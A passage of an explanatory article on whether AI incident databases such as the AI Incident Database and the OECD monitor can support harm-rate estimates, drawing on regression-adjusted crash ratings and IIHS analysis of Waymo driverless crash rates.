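# Estimating the harms of deployed AI systems from incident data, on the model of regression-adjusted crash analysis

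## Crash records and AI incident records: what each contains

Road-safety researchers use police reports on very large numbers of crashes to estimate how safe different car models are. They compare how well the models did, then use regression, a statistical technique for separating the influence of several factors, to remove the effects of the drivers, the roads and the conditions and get an estimate for the car itself.

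AI systems now have users on the scale that cars do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the reach of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT in the billions of people. Public databases hold thousands of reports of AI incidents, including robotaxi collisions, voice-cloning scams and invented citations in court filings. Researchers estimate the safety of cars from crash records. Whether they can estimate the harms of AI systems from incident records in the same way depends largely on what those records contain, which is quite different from what crash records contain.

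### The police crash record

An officer who attends a crash fills in a standard form that records where and when it happened, which vehicles were involved, who was driving, and who was injured and how badly. Forms differ between police forces, but many also record the driver's age and sex, the speed limit, the weather and the light. Researchers can usually use the registration number to look up the car's make, model and year. Several million of these forms together give researchers a dataset.

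According to Monash University's *2025 Used Car Safety Ratings reveal safest second-hand vehicles* (2025), the 2025 Used Car Safety Ratings for Australia and New Zealand draw on police records of crashes between 1987 and 2023, covering 9.5 million vehicles and 2.6 million injured road users. The university's accident researchers used these records to rate 561 models out of five stars. They found that drivers of 2023 models had a 43 per cent lower risk of death or serious injury in a crash than drivers of cars from 2001. The risk was up to fifteen times higher in the worst models than in the best.

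With 9.5 million vehicles and only 2.6 million injured people in the file, most of the vehicles must have had nobody injured inside them. The police record therefore includes many people who crashed without being injured, and researchers can compare them with those who were injured.

### The AI incident record

The best-known collection of AI harms is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that operates under the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors follow a written guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.

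"Alleged" means that the editors word each entry to match what public sources claim or establish, without ruling on whether the claims are true. "Implicated" means that the system played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the only or main cause. The editors usually apply a but-for test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A "near harm" is a case where something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard worked.

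Entries begin with a submission. Someone sends in a source, such as a news story, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and an editor checks it against five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Is the evidence good enough?

A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on does not normally count as an incident, and neither does an ordinary service outage. A general warning about a technology goes into a separate class called "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this class after a backlog of such material had built up in the review queue.

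A submission that passes review becomes a numbered incident with one or more reports attached. A second newspaper story about the same event, or a lawsuit a year later, is added to the existing incident. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and fills in four fields: who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed, and which systems were involved.

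Incident 1695 is a typical recent example. An Australian patient agreed to let AI software transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the software reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. The incident appears on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, where the newest entry in mid-September 2026 was Incident 1697 and the newest source was report 7977. These serial numbers only approximate the totals, since editors sometimes merge records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a count of a little over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports two years earlier.

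Some AIID entries concern road crashes, so they can be compared directly with crash records. In Incident 1540, a Zoox robotaxi reportedly hit an open car door in San Francisco in January 2026 and allegedly injured a street ambassador. A police form on that collision would typically have boxes for the light, the weather and the road. The AIID record has no such boxes, so it contains these details only if a source mentions them.

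The AI records also cover a much wider range of events than police crash files do. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, grouped the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. The largest group was scams and impersonation, with 27, followed by political influence operations, with 25. Robotaxis were in a group of 18 with delivery robots, a surgical navigation system and an earthquake alert service. Many of the events were older, and one was dated January 2020. Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

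A single incident can also include more than one harm. In the same batch, the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and this has one incident number, as does the case of the patient with the false drug history. Paeth and colleagues give the harder example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and even less clear when the harm ended. An editor can count the whole scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately.

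Police forms also record severity, which the AIID's core fields lack. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* is an attempt to add it afterwards. A language model reads the reports on each AIID incident and rates the harm in 13 categories, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

The other large collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), runs almost without editors and finds its entries by scanning the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service takes in more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day relate to AI. One language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models then classify each article as well, and the event gets the most common label. Another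 model writes the title, the summary and details such as harm type and country, and checks whether the event is already in the monitor. The OECD says in one place on the page that this produces about ten entries a day, and in another that it produces about thirty.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The headline total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* combines the two, and stood at a little over 17,000 in mid-September 2026. The monitor's entries for a single day include the closure of twelve websites carrying deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, which counts as one incident, and a United Nations official's call for action on the risks of AI, which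 counts as one hazard.

### From counts to rates

Suppose two robotaxi companies work in the same city, and in one year company A has ten crashes and company B has six. We can't tell which is safer without knowing how much each drove. *Exposure* is the amount of use during which a harm could have occurred, which for cars is naturally measured in miles driven. The *harm rate* is the number of harms divided by exposure. If A drove ten million miles and B drove two million, A has one crash per million miles and B has three, so A has the lower rate despite having more crashes. The people behind the AI Incident Database cite aviation as an industry that learned from its accidents, and they measure its improvement with a harm rate, deaths per passenger mile, which they say has fallen 81-fold since 1970.

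B may still have a defence if its cars work the bar district at night while A's drive in the suburbs by day. Night driving in crowded streets would then be a *confounder*, a factor that affects the outcome and is unevenly spread between the systems being compared, so that an analyst mistakes its effect for theirs. The usual remedy is *regression adjustment*, in which the analyst estimates the effect of the system in a statistical model that also includes the measured confounders. Here the model would include the company, the hour and the type of street, so the analyst could compare A and B at the same hour on the same type of street. The formula behind the used-car ratings is a larger version of the same idea.

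Even a fair comparison of A with B leaves open whether either of them is any good. For that the analyst needs a *benchmark*, a comparison group against which to judge the harm rate, and for a robotaxi the obvious one is human drivers in the same city. (AI researchers use the same word for a standard set of test problems, which is a different thing.)

Then there are the crashes that no one writes down. A driver who scrapes a bollard at midnight will often go home and tell nobody. The *reporting probability* is the chance that a harm which occurred appears in the record under analysis; if the police hear about 30 of every 100 such scrapes, it is 0.3. On average, then, the number of harms in a record is a product of three quantities:

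recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

If the police had heard about only three of company B's six crashes, B's crash rate calculated from police records would be 1.5 per million miles instead of the true 3.

Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use the systems, how often that use does harm, and how likely people are to report the harm. Citing the AIID, Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. If use grew 50 per cent a year, that alone would produce the rise, without any change in the systems. The same growth in either the harm rate or the probability of reporting would also produce it.

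### Before release and after

Most safety testing happens before a product reaches the public. A car maker crashes a new model into a barrier at a set speed with dummies in the seats. An AI developer runs a new model through prompts and simulated tasks and counts how often it does something dangerous. This is prospective assessment, an attempt to predict harm. Retrospective analysis examines what happened to real users after release.

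Incident records are needed even when tests are good, partly because tests can easily miss rare harms. If a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing, even if the test is perfectly realistic. Once the chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, the same flaw harms about 100 people daily.

Tests can also be unrealistic, because testers choose the conditions and users will meet some that no tester thought of. Atherton and McGregor caution that a system can change a great deal while keeping its brand name, so a result from launch day may describe software that nobody runs any more. Checking whether the tests predicted harm requires a record of real harm. Car buyers have both crash tests and ratings from real crashes, and the ratings are a check on the tests.

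Different users would want different things from such an analysis. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks, finding out whether safeguards work, and pricing insurance. The last two are hard to do without some kind of rate. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice also require providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to collect and analyse data on their products after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies a method for the analysis.

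Applying crash analysis to AI systems requires three things. The first is a count of harms, with a fixed rule for what counts as one harm, so that 8,000 wrongful bans are not given the same weight as one false line in a medical file. The second is a measure of exposure, equivalent to miles driven, which could be the number of conversations, transcribed appointments or automated decisions. The third is comparable conditions, which means that either the systems have similar users doing similar things or the analyst has measured the differences well enough to adjust for them.

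## How regression turns crash records into a safety rating

Monash University's accident researchers count harms from the police forms. They measure exposure in crashes rather than miles, calculating how often a car injures its driver once it has crashed, so they need no mileage data. They use regression to make the conditions comparable.

The safety ratings estimate *crashworthiness*, or how well a vehicle protects its own driver from death or serious injury once a crash has happened. *Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data* (Newstead, Rampollard and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole procedure and applies it to 805 car models built between 1982 and 2020.

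### Injury risk and injury severity

The rating is the product of two probabilities:

C = R × S

R is the injury risk, the chance that a driver is hurt in a crash bad enough for a vehicle to need towing. S is the injury severity, the chance that a hurt driver is killed or hospitalised. C is therefore the chance that a driver in such a crash is killed or hospitalised, so lower is better. The Swedish insurer Folksam first measured crashworthiness this way, in 1989.

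Across all the vehicles, 18.52 of every 100 drivers in tow-away crashes were hurt, and 22.40 of every 100 hurt drivers died or went into hospital. About 4 of every 100 drivers in tow-away crashes therefore died or went into hospital (0.1852 × 0.2240 = 0.0415). Large SUVs had the lowest rate, at 3.06 per 100, and light cars (the smallest class) had the highest, at 5.55.

### The regression, written out

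A car's raw R is the number of its drivers who were injured divided by the number who crashed. This ratio overstates the danger of a car bought mostly by elderly people, who are easier to injure, or by people who live along country highways. Newstead and colleagues therefore use logistic regression, the usual form of regression for outcomes that either happen or don't.

Logistic regression works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 per cent risk of injury means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The logarithm of the odds can be any number, positive or negative, so an analyst can calculate it by adding one term for each factor, whereas adding up probabilities could give a total above 100 per cent.

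For injury risk the equation is:

log(R / (1 − R)) = constant + car model + driver's sex + driver's age + speed limit + number of vehicles + jurisdiction + year + interactions

For severity it has the same form, with its own set of numbers:

log(S / (1 − S)) = constant + car model + driver's sex + driver's age + speed limit + number of vehicles + jurisdiction + year + interactions

"Car model" stands for a list of numbers, one per model, that the researchers want to estimate. The other terms are the *covariates*, the factors they adjust for. Age has three classes (up to 25, 26 to 59, and 60 or over), speed limit has two (up to 75 km/h, and 80 km/h or over), and number of vehicles has two (one, and more than one). Jurisdiction is the Australian state or New Zealand, and year is the year of the crash. Fitting the regression means finding the values for all these terms that best match the recorded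 injuries.

The interactions let the effect of one factor depend on another. For example, a high speed limit may matter more when a car hits a tree than when it rear-ends another moving car. The researchers used a stepwise procedure, which tries terms one after another, to choose the interactions that had an important influence on injury. Some of these combine four factors, such as sex, speed limit, jurisdiction and number of vehicles.

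They fit R and S separately because the same factor can affect the two differently. Newstead and colleagues note that women are more likely to get hurt in a crash, while men's injuries tend to be worse.

### A worked example

Suppose two cars, A and B, protect their drivers equally well. Slow-zone crashes injure 10 per cent of drivers in either car, and fast-zone crashes injure 30 per cent. Car A sells in rural areas and has half its crashes in fast zones, while car B sells in cities and has a tenth of its crashes in fast zones.

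| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-zone crashes | 500 | 900 |
| Drivers hurt in them | 50 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Fast-zone crashes | 500 | 100 |
| Drivers hurt in them | 150 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| All crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All drivers hurt | 200 (20%) | 120 (12%) |

In the raw figures A looks far worse than B, with an injury risk of 20 per cent against 12, or odds of injury 1.8 times as high. Adding the speed zone to the regression reduces the difference to zero. For both cars the odds of injury are about 0.11 in slow zones and 0.43 in fast ones, which is 3.9 times as high, so the speed zone accounts for the whole difference between A and B. To convert this result back into a risk, the analyst gives both cars the same mix of crashes. In the two files together, 30 per cent of crashes were in fast zones, and with that mix the injury risk is 16 per cent for drivers of either car.

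The adjustment worked because "fast" meant the same thing for both cars. Suppose the fast class instead covers roads with limits of 80 km/h, where either car would injure 20 per cent of drivers, and roads with limits of 110 km/h, where either would injure 40 per cent. If all of A's fast crashes were on the 110 roads and all of B's on the 80 roads, A would look twice as dangerous in the fast class, and the regression would wrongly attribute the difference to the car. This is *residual confounding*, the distortion that remains after adjustment because a confounder was unmeasured or measured badly. Some is likely in the real ratings, which use only two speed classes. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex may remove a little of it, since young drivers and men may go faster than the limit suggests.

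### From estimates to stars

A car model with few crashes can't give a stable estimate, so Newstead and colleagues left out any model with fewer than 100 drivers involved in crashes or fewer than 20 injured. Even above that minimum, the precision varies a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval for R is 0.67 percentage points wide for the 1997–2002 Holden Commodore, one of the most common cars in the data, and 19.2 points wide for the 1985–1987 Nissan 300C/Laurel.

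The researchers multiply each model's adjusted R by its adjusted S and divide the results into five equal groups from lowest to highest, using cars built since 2000 to set the boundaries. In 2022, a car scoring below about 2.5 per 100 got five stars for crashworthiness, and one scoring above about 4.5 got one star. Because the stars rank cars against each other, no car's rating would change if every car improved by the same proportion.

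Until recently the stars also depended on how precise each estimate was. The researchers dropped this criterion because it made a car with more recorded crashes more likely to get a low rating, simply for having a narrower confidence interval.

*Vehicle Safety Ratings Estimated from Police-Reported Crash Data* (Rampollard, Keall and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of models with a crashworthiness estimate to 867 and added an Overall Safety rating, which combines protection in a crash with the ability to avoid one. The core method appears unchanged, since a companion report, *Trends in the safety of the New Zealand vehicle fleet* (Rampollard, Keall and colleagues, 2025), still combines injury risk with injury severity and adjusts for the driver's sex and age, the speed limit, the number of vehicles and the year.

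### Why these factors and no others

Data availability shaped the choice of covariates more than theory did. The six factors were the ones that all six jurisdictions' databases had in common. Others were available from only one source, and including them would have drastically cut the number of usable cases. Even with only six factors, the injury-risk file shrank from 5.1 million drivers to 3.1 million once the researchers had kept only the car models of interest and the drivers with complete details.

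The list omits weather and light, although many police forms have boxes for them. This may not matter much for comparing cars. Rain in Melbourne makes crashes more likely for every model, so it distorts the comparison only if some models do more of their driving in the wet. Snow is probably a bigger problem, since people who live with it have a reason to buy four-wheel drives.

In *An Analysis of Recent Improvements to Vehicle Safety*, written for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Glassbrenner (2012) tried to separate the vehicle's share of road safety from human and environmental effects. Her regression for injuries in a crash includes whether the driver had been drinking and whether the occupant wore a seat belt, both of which the Monash regression lacks. It also includes the type of crash (such as a frontal impact or a rollover), the occupant's age and sex, and the vehicle's type and model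 year. Although she aimed to separate out environmental effects, the regression includes neither weather nor light.

Glassbrenner built a second regression for the chance of having a crash at all in 100,000 miles. She says it has no environmental controls, because nobody had collected the exposure data, such as how many miles people drove in the rain. She also had no figures for miles driven drunk or by experienced drivers, so she used the age of the car as a rough guide to how people drove it.

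In her raw figures, cars appeared to get worse at avoiding crashes with each model year until about 1995. After adjustment, she found steady improvement. The estimated chance of a crash in 100,000 miles fell from 30 per cent for a car of model year 2000 to 25 per cent for one of 2008, and the chance of escaping a crash uninjured rose from 79 to 82 per cent. The fall in crashes is less certain than the rise in uninjured escapes, because it relies on the car's age as a proxy for the driver's habits.

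### What a file of injuries can't show

Two of the six jurisdictions contribute only half of what the method needs. Victoria's police file is reliable only for crashes in which someone was hurt, and New Zealand's records of crashes without injury have too little information about the vehicles. Queensland's file has the same gap from 2011 onwards.

The New Zealand file shows what goes wrong if an analyst ignores which crashes are recorded. About 207,000 of its roughly 410,000 drivers were hurt, giving an injury risk of 50 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in the four Australian states with fuller records. The New Zealand figure is inflated because the file includes only crashes in which someone was hurt. An uninjured driver appears only if someone else in the crash was hurt, so a driver who hits a tree alone and walks away unhurt is left out.

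Newstead and colleagues therefore use data from Victoria and New Zealand only for S. Those records list injured drivers and how badly each was hurt, which is enough to calculate the share of injured drivers who died or were admitted to hospital. For R, they use data from New South Wales, South Australia and Western Australia, plus Queensland up to 2010. The New South Wales records for 1999 to 2004 show who was hurt but not how badly, so those years count towards R but not S.

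The researchers also rate how dangerous each car is to other people, but they can't calculate a pedestrian's risk of injury, because people everywhere rarely report collisions that leave the pedestrian unhurt.

A record that contains only harms can show how severe they were, but not how likely. This matters because most of the difference between groups of vehicles is in the likelihood. Light cars have a C 81 per cent higher than that of large SUVs. Their R is 69 per cent higher, while their S is only 7 per cent higher. An analyst who had only files like Victoria's would see the 7 per cent difference and might conclude that the two groups are about equally safe.

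The AI Incident Database is much more like Victoria's file than New South Wales's. Its editors accept only harms and near harms. If severity ratings were added, an analyst could estimate what share of the recorded harms were serious, provided that serious and minor harms were equally likely to be recorded. The analyst couldn't estimate the chance that using a system leads to harm, because the database has no equivalent of the driver who crashed but wasn't injured.

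### Starting from the crash

Researchers who measure injuries per crash don't need to count miles driven, but a car then gets no credit for the crashes it avoids. Its rating can even get worse if those crashes would have been mostly minor, because the remaining crashes have more injuries on average.

Suppose the cars of one model have 100 tow-away crashes a year. Eighty are mild, and 10 per cent of the drivers in them get hurt. Twenty are violent, and half of the drivers in them get hurt. That makes 8 + 10 = 18 injuries, so R is 18 per cent. The maker then adds automatic emergency braking, which prevents half of the mild crashes and none of the violent ones. That leaves 60 crashes and 4 + 10 = 14 injuries, so R rises to 23 per cent. Four fewer drivers get hurt each year, but the car's rating gets worse. Adjusting for the speed limit doesn't correct this if the mild and violent crashes happen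 on the same roads.

Brakes can also improve the rating, because even when they come on too late to prevent a violent crash, they may turn it into a mild one.

Newstead and colleagues deal with the problem by estimating crash avoidance separately. For each safety technology in a car they take the share of all crashes that it could affect (c) and the share of those that it prevents (a), and then calculate:

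proportion of crashes not avoided = 1 − the sum of c × a over all the technologies

High-speed emergency braking, for example, could affect about 26 per cent of small-SUV crashes and prevents 22 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all small-SUV crashes. Some technologies act on the same crashes, so the researchers correct for the overlap. A full set of the technologies would prevent between 10.6 per cent of crashes (for light cars) and 16.8 per cent (for large SUVs).

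Multiplying R × S by the proportion of crashes not avoided gives an overall rating. In the invented example, 60 per cent of the crashes still happen with the braking, so the overall rating is 23.3 per cent × 0.6, or 14 per cent, which is correctly lower than the original 18 per cent.

The weakness is that the values of a come from general studies of each technology, not from crashes of the car being rated. Two small SUVs with the same list of equipment get the same credit, even if one has much better brakes. The Monash team previously used each model's own crashes per registered vehicle, adjusted by quasi-induced exposure (a way of inferring mileage from vehicles that were struck when their drivers were not at fault), but the estimates for single models were too imprecise to be much use.

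The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, divides each model's driver deaths by the total years its cars were registered, rather than by the number of crashes. The rate therefore reflects both how often a car crashes and how well it protects people when it does. According to IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026), the average for 2023 models was 37 deaths per million registered years. The Kia Rio had 170, and six models had none.

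Those rates include a good deal about the drivers. IIHS adjusts only for their age and sex, with a formula in IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026):

adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48P) / 1.30

P is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers who died. The adjustment raises the rate by about a third if half of them were women of that age, because the drivers account for part of such a car's good record, and lowers it by 23 per cent if none were.

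The formula does not include speed or daily mileage. The Dodge Charger HEMI, a muscle car, has a rate of 127, and the president of IIHS says such cars are dangerous mainly because of how people drive them. IIHS also points out that cheap cars may look worse than they are if their owners include more new drivers or more people who commute between two jobs. The Monash method is less affected by differences in mileage because it divides by the number of crashes, which rises with miles driven. It is still affected by fast driving, which makes each crash more severe.

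### What the ratings assume

Newstead and colleagues list their assumptions at the end of the report. One is that the police record injuries, hospital stays and deaths equally accurately for every make and model. If half of all crashes without injury went unreported, every car's R would be too high, but the ranking would stay the same as long as the missing crashes were spread evenly across models. If the owners of old cars were less likely to call the police after a harmless crash, however, the file would leave out more of their uninjured drivers, and old cars would look more dangerous than they are.

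The regression protects against some changes in record-keeping. New South Wales stopped counting people as hospital admissions if they never got beyond the emergency department, which cut the number of serious injuries recorded for 2005 to 2017 by 19 per cent, even though the cars had not changed. The terms for jurisdiction and year can absorb a shift like that only if it affects every car model alike. The researchers rely on the year term to deal with a similar break in the Victorian data.

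They also assume that the logistic equation has the right form, that the police wrote down the registration numbers correctly, and that the adjustments removed the influence of the other main factors in the data. The data don't show how hard the impact was, which is the most obvious cause of injury. The speed limit is a poor substitute, since a car can hit a wall at 40 or at 100 on the same street. If some models attract drivers who crash at higher speeds than other drivers of the same age and sex, the regression attributes the extra injuries to the car.

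The researchers reply that earlier work found that differences between ratings were mostly due to the vehicles themselves. That work was done in 1992 with crashes from 1990 and earlier, so it is fairly weak evidence for ratings of modern cars.

Other limits matter less. The ratings cover only drivers, but in 95 per cent of crashes the driver is the worst-injured person in the car. Where an airbag was optional, the researchers usually can't tell which cars had one, so the rating averages cars with and without one.

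### Do crash tests predict deaths on the road?

Records of real crashes also make it possible to check the laboratory. In the IIHS front crash test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 40 mph, so the energy of the impact depends on the car's own weight. The result can therefore rank cars of similar size but can't compare a small car with a large SUV. (Whether an analyst of real crashes should adjust for weight is a dispute of its own.)

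The evidence is strongest where the crash resembles the test. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) covers a test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. In head-on crashes between two rated cars, a driver's odds of dying were about 74 per cent lower in a car rated "good", the top rating, than in one rated "poor". The confidence limits ran from 28 to 91 per cent, so the benefit was probably real but its size was very uncertain. In two-vehicle crashes of all kinds between similar cars, the odds were 34 per cent lower, which was not statistically significant. Good cars generally had fewer deaths per registered vehicle than poor ones, but the two middle grades didn't always fall in between.

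Side impacts gave a cleaner result. In the IIHS side test, a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. IIHS researchers compared the ratings with real side crashes from 2000 to 2009, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2011) reports that in driver's-side crashes, drivers were 49 per cent less likely to die in a car rated marginal than in one rated poor, 64 per cent less likely in one rated acceptable and 70 per cent less likely in one rated good. Every car in the comparison had side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the difference, and the strength of the car's structure was the best single predictor.

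Crash tests predict deaths better than they predict injuries of all kinds, perhaps because most police-reported crashes are much milder than a 40 mph impact with a barrier. Monash University's *Ratings & fleet analysis* summarises two decades of comparisons between test scores and police records. Work on three US states found only weak correlations between frontal test results and the risk of injury on the road. Monash's researchers reviewed research on the Australian tests and called the correlation "far from perfect". But in British and German data, cars with more stars from Euro NCAP, the European testing programme, protected their drivers better on average.

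Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They estimated how many people would have died if the share of cars rated good had stayed where it was when each test began. The figure comes from the organisation that runs the tests. It also depends on the link between ratings and deaths, so it can't be evidence for that link.

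Field data can improve the tests as well as check them. A test score combines several measurements, such as the results of the front and side impacts, and someone has to decide how much each counts. Monash's researchers chose new weights for the parts of the Australian and European scores by comparing them with real crashes. The reweighted scores matched what happened on the road substantially better, and the change required no new crash tests.

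## Crash rates when software is the driver

The Monash ratings adjust for the driver's age and sex, which are confounders when a person is driving. In a driverless car, the software is the driver and part of the product, so the estimate should include the effects of its faults, such as braking late or misjudging a gap.

Studies of driverless cars usually count crashes per mile, because crashworthiness leaves out crash avoidance, which is most of a driver's job. They need the mileage of both the cars and the human drivers they are compared with. Analysts still have to match the place, the type of road and the reporting rules. The rules are harder to match than they were for used cars, because robotaxi companies and private drivers report crashes under very different ones.

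Calling the software the driver is a slight simplification, because Waymo's remote staff give its cars extra information when the software has trouble interpreting a situation. Waymo's crash rate therefore describes the whole service, including the remote staff, and is an average over every software version in use during the period.

The analyst also has to decide which human drivers to compare the software with. The average human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is a fair benchmark for how people actually drive but a lenient one for how well a careful person could drive. A crash rate for careful drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

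### What the companies have to report

In 2021 NHTSA issued the *Standing General Order*, which makes companies report crashes involving driving automation. It covers driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise and "Level 4" cars, which drive themselves within set limits of place and weather. A crash involving a Level 4 car falls under the order if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA collected the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls.

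Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. One filing describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Private drivers usually have to tell the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a set sum ($1,000 in California and Texas, $300 in Arizona), and they often fail to report even those crashes. Comparing the two sets of records directly will therefore make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

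The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city and year, while its competitors publish little or nothing, so only Waymo has a well-founded crash rate. That rate may not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimated that driverless cars from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had a higher crash rate in San Francisco than Waymo's. The comparison used only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise.

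### From 1,692 filings to 64 crashes

The fullest independent comparison comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 1,692 filings on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and two firms sometimes reported the same crash.

The researchers then read the narratives, the written accounts that companies supply with each report. They removed 88 incidents that happened off public roads, 107 in which a person was driving, and 76 that weren't crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Some incidents fit more than one of these categories, so the total removed was 239. They also removed two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

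For each of the 736 cases, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. A crash that passes this test is *police-reportable*. An airbag going off was enough. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally wasn't. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on how to code each case, and all three discussed any that remained in dispute.

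They judged 80 crashes police-reportable, 79 possibly so and 577 not. To avoid understating the crash rate, they counted the possible cases as reportable, making 159 crashes, or 22 per cent. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal records. They found them for 68 per cent of the crashes judged reportable, 42 per cent of the possible cases and 16 per cent of the rest, so the judgements have some validity.

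Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes, and 64 of those cars had no human driver aboard. Waymo's fleet had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. For comparison, Teoh and colleagues used police records from the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75.

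The result depends heavily on the filter. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes among the 736 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, about 80 per cent higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 clear cases would put it 88 per cent lower. But the filter would have to be badly wrong to reverse the finding. Waymo would need 203 police-reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 they set aside.

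Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated this judgement using a language model to apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to the narratives, and got a similar result. For the same range of cases the IIHS researchers used, the model labelled 26.8 per cent of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6 per cent. If Waymo's count of driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million, still 61 per cent below the human rate.

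Both efforts rely on what the companies wrote, and Jang found that the companies leave things out. In 46 per cent of the crashes where the report form named a police agency, the model labelled the crash not reportable and the narrative never mentioned the police. The companies' wording also affects the results. The recorded damage showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them based on the operators' accounts.

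### Results by city and type of crash

The overall figure does not show the large differences between cities. Teoh and colleagues give no confidence intervals for single cities, but the crash counts are enough to calculate them, assuming crashes are independent.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Waymo compared with humans (95% interval) |
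|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower (66% to 84% lower) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower (37% to 89% lower) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher (87% lower to 3.7 times as high) |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The San Francisco result is more interesting because its interval only just excludes no difference.

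Adjusting for where Waymo drove barely changes the estimated reduction in crashes. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is highest, while the human benchmark is spread differently over the four cities. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, or 67 per cent fewer, which is almost the same as the published reduction.

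The differences between crash types are at least as large. A rate ratio of 0.5 means Waymo's cars had half as many crashes of a given type per mile as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
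| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Hit a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Any type, with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

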